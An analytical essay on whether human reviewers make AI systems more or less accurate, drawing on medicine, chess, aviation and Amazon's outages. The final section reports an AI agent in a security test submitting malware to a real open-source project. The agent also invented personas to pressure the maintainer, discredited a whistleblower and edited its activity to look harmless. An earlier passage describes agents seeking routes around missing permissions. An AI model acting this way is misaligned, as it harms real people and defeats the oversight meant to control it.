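# Do human reviewers cause AI failures or correct them? The dispute over "human in the loop"

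## What the claim says and how it can be tested

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve, or may change, an AI system's output before it takes effect. Examples include a doctor who signs off on a treatment plan drafted by software and a programmer who reads an AI-written change before it goes live. That person is the reviewer, and an override is when the reviewer replaces the system's output with a different one.

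Companies and regulators mostly treat the human reviewer as a safeguard. Some engineers, physicians and investors now argue instead that people account for most failures of AI systems, and that removing those people would lower the failure rate.

The claim that reviewers cause AI failures usually appears with the claim that removing them would reduce failures, but either can be true without the other. If a reviewer stops nine out of ten wrong orders, every remaining failure is one the reviewer let through, so the reviewer appears to be the cause. Yet removing the reviewer would multiply the failures by ten. Conversely, software may cause nearly every failure, while a reviewer who catches none of them and occasionally spoils a good output still makes things slightly worse.

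Many people who blame humans for AI failures still want more human review. Accounting Today's *Humans*, an article on AI mistakes in accounting, traces most of them to users who never check the software's output, and the experts interviewed there want more human review. After an outage at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The newsletter Last Week in AWS pointed out that the proposed fix, mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes, would put more people in the loop. In March 2026, after failures on its retail site, Amazon blamed one of them on an engineer who had followed bad advice that an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents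 that promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site, though Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules. Amazon also conceded that its own systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

These two outages also show how loose the word "people" is in the diagnosis. It covers users, administrators and reviewers, but the remedy removes only reviewers. The engineer who took the agent's advice was more or less a reviewer, since they could have rejected it. Whoever misconfigured the access controls was not reviewing anything, and a fully automated process would have run on the same faulty permissions.

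In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler and the investors Vinod and Neal Khosla. Emanuel and colleagues argue that where AI alone consistently beats people alone, adding a person to correct it is likely to make the results worse. They limit this claim to five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

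### In the loop and on the loop

Gina Montgomery, who directs AI work at the accounting firm Armanino, told Accounting Today about a medical client whose AI system ordered its supplies. In an order for gloves, the system misread a unit field and confused 20 boxes with 20 cases. The human in the loop, who checked the order by hand, noticed the error and saved the client from an expensive mistake.

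A driver on a motorway whose car steers and brakes by itself is *on* the loop, because the system acts while the person watches and can step in. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, an order that needs approval waits, while the car keeps going. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) treat this default, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits to be told to act, as one of several choices that talk of loops tends to hide.

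The vocabulary is older than modern AI. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to control engineering, aerospace, military systems and simulation. In those fields the loop was a real circuit. Wilson and colleagues reproduce an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers in which a robot's sensors send signals to a controller, which sends instructions back to the robot's motors. An extended circuit lets a distant operator monitor or reprogram the machine. "On the loop" spread through research on military, aviation and vehicle systems as automation increased and designers tried to eliminate "human error". Wilson and colleagues object that a system that decides on a loan or a diagnosis has no such return path. In their view, the phrase now makes arrangements sound safe when nobody has properly described them.

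They are right that the phrase is used loosely. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) includes ordinary chatbot use among its meanings, because a person has to prompt the chatbot. Other writers apply it to people who correct a model's answers during training. Neither group reviews outputs before they take effect, so evidence about them doesn't settle whether reviewers help.

Removing the human can also be a matter of degree. In April 2026, Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that cyber defence had moved from a human-in-the-loop strategy to one that AI leads and humans oversee, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. This shift puts humans "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". Emanuel and colleagues want to go further for their five tasks because they expect people in either position to make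 the results worse.

### Three quantities called a failure rate

People who argue about the failure rate of AI are often talking about different numbers.

The share of business AI projects that companies abandon does not show whether human reviewers cause errors or correct them. A firm may try out a system for processing invoices and drop it a year later because the price went up, the data were disorganized or the staff ignored it. The project failed as an investment, but that does not show whether the clerk who checked the invoices made them more or less accurate.

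Another measure is the share of recorded incidents blamed on a person. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and describes AI-related harms as systematically under-reported. A worse problem for judging reviewers is that nobody counts the times a system ran without incident, and a routine catch like the glove order seldom becomes a report. A collection of incidents therefore over-represents the reviewers who failed. The share blamed on people also depends on who assigns the blame. US road-safety officials have attributed 94% of crashes to driver error, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in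 Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) warns that the label "human error" tends to obscure faults in the system around the person.

The remaining quantity is the share of individual outputs that are wrong when they take effect, such as the share of a thousand scan readings that are wrong when they reach the patient's file. Only this measure bears directly on the remedy, because a researcher can take it on the same scans with and without the reviewer. Its weakness is that it counts a missed tumour and a misspelt name equally, so a reviewer who lets small errors through but stops the rare disaster will look worse than they should.

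### What a test has to compare

A proper test needs results for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, all on the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that the person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either alone.

They illustrate the difference with an experiment that varied the task but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. The AI alone scored 73%, and people who saw its predictions scored 69%. The predictions made people much more accurate, which is augmentation, but there was no synergy because the AI alone still did better. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone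 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

Removing the people would have given the best results in detecting fake reviews, but it would have lowered accuracy in the bird task by 17 points. Without an AI-alone condition, the combination of person and AI would have appeared successful in both cases. Much of the published evidence can mislead in this way. Deciding whether to remove a reviewer requires comparing the person and AI together with the AI alone. A comparison with the unaided person shows only whether to give that person the AI in the first place. A lack of synergy does not always count against the reviewer either, because the person alone may do best, in which case it is the AI that should be removed.

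Most experiments don't compare people working with AI against the AI alone, which is the comparison needed to judge whether removing the person would help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effect sizes (standardised measures of the difference between two conditions) from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of them, under 9%, came with a result for the AI alone, partly because the inclusion rules required a person-alone result but not an AI-alone one. Most of the evidence on removal therefore comes from this small subset, in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

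Reviewers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right, whether from dislike of machines or from misjudgement. The people in the hotel-review task scored below the AI, so they must have overruled more of its correct predictions than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

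A randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 clearly demonstrated automation bias. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published it as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and Bihorac (2026) describes it in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. In the trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult an AI as they went. Half of them received accurate suggestions throughout, while the other half received three suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors. In one case, the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disorder of nerve and muscle, but the AI suggested ALS and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic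 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate advice.

The trial shows that bad advice makes trained people perform worse, but not whether the physicians did better or worse than the software would have done alone. The AI in the flawed group was wrong by design in three of the six cases, and without a physician all three errors would have remained.

Testing the claim is also complicated because "both together" covers many arrangements, and the order of work may decide the result. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT diagnosed better than either alone, but only when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first, the pair did worse than ChatGPT alone.

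Results can also go out of date as models improve. The blogger Fuqua summarises an experiment that graded work on a seven-point scale. Unaided people averaged about 3.5, and the strongest models averaged above 6. Work that people submitted with a model's help averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong, because reviewers improved the weak models' drafts but often made the strong models' drafts worse. Emanuel told the trade magazine Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that as AI improves, a doctor's correction is more likely to be a mistake. If he is right, a two-year-old finding that reviewers helped may no longer hold.

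### Why the answer is worth money

Review takes paid staff time, and more output requires more of it. *Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, cites March 2026 figures from the software vendor Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median time spent reviewing a code change rose by 441.5%, and changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani thinks nobody chose to skip review and reviewers couldn't keep up. Skipping review saves firms money, but it is dangerous if reviewers catch serious errors. If reviewers mostly add errors, firms are paying for reviews that delay the work and make it worse.

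The law favours keeping a person in place regardless of the evidence. In its summary of the JAMA essay, the clinical reference service epocrates notes that American medicine has no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability both assume human supervision. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight. EU data-protection law attaches certain rights only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a firm can escape some duties by adding a reviewer who does very little. IBM has called relying on humans in the loop "liability laundering".

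The answer also affects staffing. Roytburg lists 30,000 corporate layoffs at Amazon in two rounds, 4,000 at the payments company Block and 4,000 support jobs at Salesforce. The companies mostly cited efficiency, and none had shown that its reviewers caused errors. A firm that believed its reviewers caused errors would have reason to cut much further. The people arguing also have a stake in the answer. The Khoslas' firm invests in AI companies, and the American Medical Association, which insists on a central role for physicians, represents physicians.

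The dispute has settled into three positions. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once the AI is the better performer, a reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The American Medical Association, whose AI framework is the subject of Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, holds that reviewers stop failures that would otherwise get through, and that they must stay. Wilson and colleagues, and the World Economic Forum in *The oversight paradox* (2026), blame the job that organisations have given the reviewer. *The oversight paradox* warns that each advance in AI requires overseers to know more while taking away the practice that would teach them.

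## The case that human reviewers make AI systems worse

The argument for removing reviewers starts with tasks on which AI alone has become more accurate than people alone. A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI will often fail to see which of its outputs are wrong, so their overrides will replace more right answers than wrong ones. As AI improves, it makes fewer errors, and reviewers who seldom do the work themselves lose the skill to correct them.

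In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel uses the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time to argue that human reviewers can make an AI's results worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's wrong outputs but introduces errors into 2% of its correct ones. If the AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the reviewer fixes 100 errors and adds 16. If it gets 999 right, the same reviewer fixes the one error half the time and adds about 20 on average. The argument assumes that people override a nearly perfect system as often as a mediocre one, which would need to be checked against evidence of how reviewers behave.

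In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) extends the argument beyond medicine. He separates agency, the decision to start a task, from judgment, the choices someone makes while carrying it out, and thinks human judgment is losing its value much faster than agency. He describes a "Trough of Mediocrity" in which AI has passed competent professionals but not the very best, so most reviewers do harm while a few exceptional ones still help. He also expects firms to drop human reviewers if AI alone is 95% accurate, instantly and almost for free, and a person needs half an hour of paid work to raise that to 96%. Firms might do so, but the reviewer in this example still removes a fifth of the errors, so the example doesn't show that human review makes results worse, only that it may improve them too little to justify the cost.

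### Whether AI already beats physicians working alone

Emanuel and colleagues rely on studies published since January 2024 that compare AI with physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the main results:

- **Getting the facts from a patient.** Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, went through 159 simulated consultations. Physicians who graded them approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors.
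- **Diagnosis.** OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- **Choosing tests.** On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) puts the cost at $2,396 a case, against $2,963 for the physicians.
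- **Treatment.** AMIE prescribed appropriately in 90% of cases and primary care doctors in 37%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).
- **Chronic disease.** The evidence includes a 2023 trial of an AI that adjusted insulin doses.

These gaps are large, but some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. The physicians in the Microsoft study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, unlike doctors in ordinary practice. Emanuel and colleagues warn that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. They also note that physicians still matched or beat AI at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and at cases with unusual features. In radiology, they think a person and AI together work best.

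The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, newer models have also replaced the ones in the essay's own evidence. That probably strengthens the essay's case that AI beats physicians, since the newer models are stronger. It helps less with the essay's claims about how reviewers behave, because a study of doctors using an old model can't show how they will treat a new one.

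Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. In a separate article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla discloses an investment in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded and says that doctors there supervise AI assistants. He therefore has a stake in at least one business that uses this arrangement, though he expects AI alone to outperform it.

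### Why a reviewer would spoil good answers

Even if AI beat physicians on all five tasks, that would not show that AI alone does better than a physician working with AI. To support that claim, Emanuel and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 106 experiments and one of 52 clinical studies, and propose two causes, algorithm aversion and loss of skill. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject find aversion, and that highly trained experts show it most. That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how many correct outputs a doctor would reject. Nielsen adds that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. If so, they may accept routine advice with little scrutiny and overrule the AI when its advice matters most.

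In one study the essay cites, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to GPT-4 reached 76%. Nielsen notes that physicians without it also scored about 76%, so access gave the doctors almost no benefit. But they weren't strictly reviewers, because nobody gave them a finished diagnosis to approve. Some of the gap may come from questions they never asked the chatbot rather than correct answers they rejected.

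A study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic comes closer to actual review. Each patient chatted with an AI, which recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made the decision. Graders rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'.

The study has serious limits, several of which appear in Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. The complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, and the graders knew where each recommendation came from. In 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, and a clinic without physicians would need someone to treat those patients. The physicians also had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so the whole ten-point gap cannot be attributed to overrides.

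Reviewers also make the opposite error of accepting wrong outputs. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. As in the Pakistan trial, the AI's errors would also have stood without a reviewer. A reviewer can do worse than the AI alone only by rejecting correct outputs, so the essay's conclusion depends on doctors' aversion to the AI and gets weaker the more they defer to it.

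### Brandwine on attention

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, worries more about bored experts than stubborn ones. In a June 2026 interview with The Register, which The Next Web reported, he said that people repeatedly asked to approve or reject an AI agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

He attributes this to "normalisation of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. People take a shortcut and nothing bad happens, so they take it again, until the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. In Brandwine's example, a nurse in an emergency room responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the staff become less disciplined about responding, and eventually they miss a real emergency.

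The same thing could easily happen to someone approving an agent's commands. Each time they approve a command without reading it and nothing goes wrong, it becomes easier to do it again. A better AI would make this worse, because they could approve commands carelessly for longer before something went wrong.

Brandwine's engineer has stopped reading and changes nothing, unlike Emanuel's doctor, who distrusts the AI and changes too much. If the engineer approves everything, the outputs are the same as they would be without a reviewer, only slower and more expensive. The main danger is that colleagues believe someone is checking and leave out other safeguards. That would justify calling the review useless or falsely reassuring, but Brandwine's evidence is an analogy with nurses rather than a count of errors with and without reviewers.

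He said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", but he didn't say that Amazon should remove people entirely. He proposes "accountability end to end", under which whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even if they never approved the individual steps. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. Amazon combines this with fixed bans on destructive actions, a cap on each agent's privileges, and permissions set for each task.

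Agents may try to get around these limits. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, decide to delete and recreate it, then look for another way to do so when they learn they lack permission. He said that explaining why the action would do damage worked much better. People at Amazon still choose the limits, write the explanations and take the blame.

### Lost practice among endoscopists

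The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can flag suspected ones on the video as the doctor works. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies performed without such software at four Polish centres that had introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

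The drop is big for such a short time, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of it. *AI eroding cognitive skills in doctors* (2025) says the researchers observed that clinicians became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. But the researchers counted adenomas and didn't measure motivation, so this is their explanation for the drop, not a finding.

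If the effect is real, it should worry anyone who relies on reviewers, because spotting what the software missed takes the same skill as spotting it unaided. But colonoscopy is an awkward example to use in arguing for removing people. Medical Economics lists it among the procedures that robots can't yet perform on their own, so endoscopists will still be needed even if they get worse at spotting adenomas. Fully automating other tasks would also eliminate the skills that partial automation had weakened. Emanuel accepts in Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. As a remedy that keeps the reviewer, Physicians Practice suggests that medical practices protect time for staff to practise without the software.

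### What happened in chess

Chess is the standard example of people at first improving a computer's results and later no longer helping. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. For years afterwards, teams of a human player and a program, called "centaurs", played the best chess. According to the JAMA essay that Medical Economics reports, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 programs alone had surpassed the best teams.

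Sources disagree about when centaurs lost their edge. Nielsen says they were at the top for "about a decade", which would end the period in the late 2000s, some ten years earlier than the essay does. He also cites a 2005 tournament in which ZackS, a team with no strong player, beat a team that included a grandmaster, and says ZackS won by always playing the program's recommended move.

Kasparov gave nearly the opposite account in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He wrote that two amateurs won by skilfully directing several computers to look deeper into particular positions, and he took the result to show that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone. If he is right, the tournament is evidence in favour of the human partner. A 2024 analysis of elite matches offers some support for the later decline, though the effect was small. According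 to Nielsen, it found that grandmasters who departed from the program's suggestion lowered their win rate by about 1 percent.

The chess record also supports the medical argument less well than those who cite it suppose. Computers beat the world champion in 1997, but people went on improving computers' results for another ten or twenty years. So people can sometimes still help an AI after it overtakes them, and the size of the gap seems to matter a lot. Nielsen puts the top programs at a rating of about 3,550 and the top players at about 2,850. If the two scales are comparable, a top player would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a top program under the standard rating formula. Few of the medical comparisons show a gap close to that large.

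The bigger difference is what the reviewer knows. A chess program sees the whole board, the rules never change, and the game ends in a result that nobody disputes. A grandmaster who overrules the program has no facts that it lacks. A doctor who overrules an AI, however, may have noticed that the patient is struggling to breathe, or that the record describes someone else. Chess is a good guide to work in which the AI has all the relevant information and anyone can check the result. For open-ended work, chess shows that human help can stop being useful, but we can't use it to predict when.

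### Replies to the essay

Much of the argument among physicians is about where the AI gets its facts. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Robert Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler to Wachter's earlier criticism. Wachter had conceded that, given a curated set of facts, AI will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubted whether AI could get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it read a prepared summary.

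Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople in that study were relaying someone else's case. One intermediary turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a patient who had it would be unlikely to do. They also cite the 461 urgent-care visits, in which the AI questioned real patients itself. This is a fair reply to the Oxford study, but simple urinary and chest complaints are a weak test of whether AI can draw out a confusing history. They also say that people in cars with automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. This comparison is less convincing because in those cars the machine corrects the person, which is the reverse of a doctor correcting an AI.

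A reader's comment on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad extends the point about facts. In a typical study, the commenter argues, an expert has already assembled the case, checked it and removed the contradictions, so the physician can correct only the AI's reasoning, which is where the AI is strongest. In a real clinic, the physician may be the only one trying to establish what is true, and the records can be absurd. The commenter cites one that showed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. The comment proposes that researchers make the AI build the case from the actual chart and score it on both the facts and the diagnosis. If reviewers are useful because they catch false premises, most of the essay's evidence would not show it.

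In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the hospital physician Sumant Ranji objects that most of the studies cited in the essay measure processes (such as ordering the right test) rather than outcomes (whether the patient gets better). He says decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that better processes don't always bring better outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

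Ranji is right that a better diagnosis score doesn't necessarily mean a healthier patient. But the Kenyan trial can't settle the dispute over reviewers, because the AI there was advising clinicians. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians wasted its advice. Ranji's standard also applies to those who want reviewers to stay, since a doctor who corrects an AI's paperwork hasn't necessarily helped anyone either. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, made a broader objection to Owens, asking whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. Perhaps it isn't, but that doesn't settle whether a doctor should be able to overrule the AI on the test.

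Prasad is more sympathetic to the essay than most of its critics. He thinks it is obviously possible that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors will worsen results by overriding it. To those who say patients will always need a human touch, he replies that an oncologist may spend 5% of the week on end-of-life conversations, and that a nurse or palliative care doctor could have many of them. He accepts that the authors profit from AI but says most JAMA essays have similar conflicts, and he would like someone without conflicts to answer each one. His main complaint is that both sides are arguing about the future, when a useful medical debate is about what to do in clinic tomorrow.

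The forecast is vague enough to invite that complaint. Emanuel and colleagues expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, so a single workflow would be enough to make the forecast true. Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the date in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, a September 2026 opinion piece for STAT News. Emanuel told Southwick that few studies have taken place in real clinics because the rules on approval, liability and payment needed to support them don't exist. But health systems have little reason to write those rules for care that hardly anyone has tested on patients.

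## The case that human reviewers prevent failures

Emanuel and his co-authors mostly rely on studies in which the doctor and the AI work from the same facts. Defenders of human review think these studies leave out much of what reviewers contribute. They say reviewers often know things the AI doesn't, cope with situations its designers never planned for, and give people affected by a decision someone to complain to. They also argue that reviewers look worse than they are because hardly anyone records the failures they prevent.

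### What the reviewer knows

IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop* (2026) quotes a practitioner named Spooner, who imagines an AI tool placing Nike in a non-sporting setting. He says Nike's staff would immediately spot this mistake, which the AI would miss.

This is a weak reason to keep a reviewer, because one sentence in the AI's instructions would probably fix the problem. It is harder to give the AI knowledge that people pick up on the spot. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quotes an airline pilot who listens in on the cabin crew's calls and so learned early that a passenger was ill. Another pilot looks more closely at the fuel before flying to Miami in August, because he knows what the thunderstorms there are like.

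Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on this kind of experience to anticipate trouble, according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019). The team found no systematic method for collecting this knowledge, which makes it hard for engineers to build it into a machine.

But this advantage shrinks as designers connect the AI to more sources. Software could also monitor the cabin crew's calls, if someone thought to connect it. A reviewer who sees only what the AI passes on has no such advantage. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a workflow in which a member of staff sees a summary of each case and can approve, edit or refer it. If the summary leaves out something important, the reviewer has less information than the AI.

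The argument for human reviewers is strongest when they have their own view of the case. In one experiment, radiologists did better when they had the patient's background information. Call workers at a child-protection agency often declined to follow faulty risk scores.

### Situations nobody planned for

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the plane lost all three hydraulic systems that powered its controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. Sarter and colleagues recount that the crew worked out how to steer a little by giving one of the remaining engines more power than the other. An off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger helped them. The plane crashed as it landed at Sioux City, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators concluded that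 no training could have prepared a crew for the manoeuvre.

Software that could only follow existing procedures would have had none to follow in this accident. A modern AI that can reason about unfamiliar problems might do better, so the accident doesn't prove that only people can cope with surprises. Sarter and colleagues also cite an image classifier that mistook an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. That example comes from a 2021 source, so it is poor evidence about current models.

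The collection includes the DC-10 accident and 13 others, all chosen because the pilots had "saved the day", so it can't show how often pilots fail in such moments. In a comparison of five accidents in which both engines failed, the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the crews did. Whether the pilots stayed calm or were too startled to respond well made a significant difference.

Smaller deviations from the plan are routine. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis that compared the paths of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with the published arrival routes. Only 12.4% kept fully to the prescribed path and altitudes. Some pilots may have been avoiding storms, but the analysis couldn't establish their reasons. It does suggest that a system automated to follow the written procedure would do something most flights don't.

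The DC-10's crew at least knew that something had gone wrong. A clerk who approves loans may get no such warning, because the form can look normal and the AI's recommendation can sound plausible even when the applicant's circumstances are unlike anything in its training data. A reviewer can improvise only if they notice that the case is unusual.

### Someone who can hear an objection

Suppose a benefits office's software rejects a claim because it has confused two people with the same name. The claimant can explain this to a reviewer, who can look at the documents and change the decision. An AI could also take the complaint, but it might check the complaint against the same mistaken record.

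This is a good reason to have a person the claimant can reach, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The office could let the software decide and send only disputed claims to staff. Approval in advance matters more when the harm is hard to undo, as with surgery, because an appeal would come too late.

Having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that the claimant is heard, either. In the workflow that the University of Kent describes, the reviewer may have dozens of cases waiting, and approving them is the quickest way through the queue. The software has already selected the facts it treats as relevant and offered one action as the default. The reviewer may be free to disagree with the AI but have no time to find out why the claimant disagrees with it.

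### Successes that nobody records

During the Second World War, Allied planners wanted to add armour to their aircraft but could cover only a few areas because of the weight. They mapped the bullet holes on returning planes and at first meant to protect the areas with the most holes. Abraham Wald, who was advising them, recommended armouring the other areas instead, because planes hit there hadn't come back.

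Holbrook and colleagues use this story to argue that aviation safety data have a similar gap. Airlines and regulators investigate accidents in detail but rarely study the flights on which a pilot dealt with a problem and landed normally. Pilots and controllers told the NASA team that they had little reason to report these problems because everyone regarded handling them as part of the job.

Investigators link human error to 70–80% of aviation accidents, but cockpit observations suggest that pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. In *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, Holbrook (2021) combined these percentages with ten years of worldwide jet records. He estimated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes.

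*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, reports about 629,000 successful flights for every accident from 2007 to 2016. Counting one intervention on a fifth of those flights gives about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000 interventions per human-error accident.

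The estimate is rough. The NASA team calls it a "thought exercise", and Holbrook presents it as an extrapolation. Holbrook cites a 2013 report for the 20%, written by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a US government and industry panel. That report makes clear that the cockpit observations come from particular airlines. The accident records, by contrast, cover the whole world.

A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every malfunction that a crew managed, however minor, but counts a pilot's mistake only if it contributed to an accident that destroyed the aircraft or killed someone. A fair comparison would compare accidents prevented with accidents caused, but nobody knows how many of the malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident.

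Even if only one intervention in 10,000 prevented an accident, pilots would still have prevented about 16 accidents for each one their errors contributed to. But this assumes that nothing else would have dealt with the malfunction. If software could have handled it just as well, the pilot's intervention made no difference.

Pilots supervise a plane's automation but also fly the plane, so they are only partly reviewers. People use accident statistics to argue for removing them. In 2016 Uber, which was planning a flying taxi service, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that moving to full autonomy as soon as possible would be safest. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, reply that removing pilots also removes whatever they do to prevent accidents, and that designers can't build this into the replacement if they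 haven't studied it.

That is a sound objection to Uber's reasoning, but it doesn't show that pilotless aircraft would crash more often. It would also take a long time to find out from accident figures, because airline accidents are so rare. Holbrook and colleagues cite estimates that, at such low accident rates, a safety change can take up to six years to show in the statistics.

### The July 2026 cyber test

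The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a rare case in which a reviewer's success left a record. In July 2026 the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

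In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

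The maintainer also had help from a stranger, who warned that the code contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, Demir had come across the code by chance and maintained his objection when two other users posted detailed arguments that he was wrong. The agent also tried to discredit him from a separate account and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Demir's objection was useful because it reached someone who could refuse the code.

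This was review in the strict sense, because the code couldn't go in until the maintainer approved it. AISI's own staff were not reviewing the agents' actions as they happened. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

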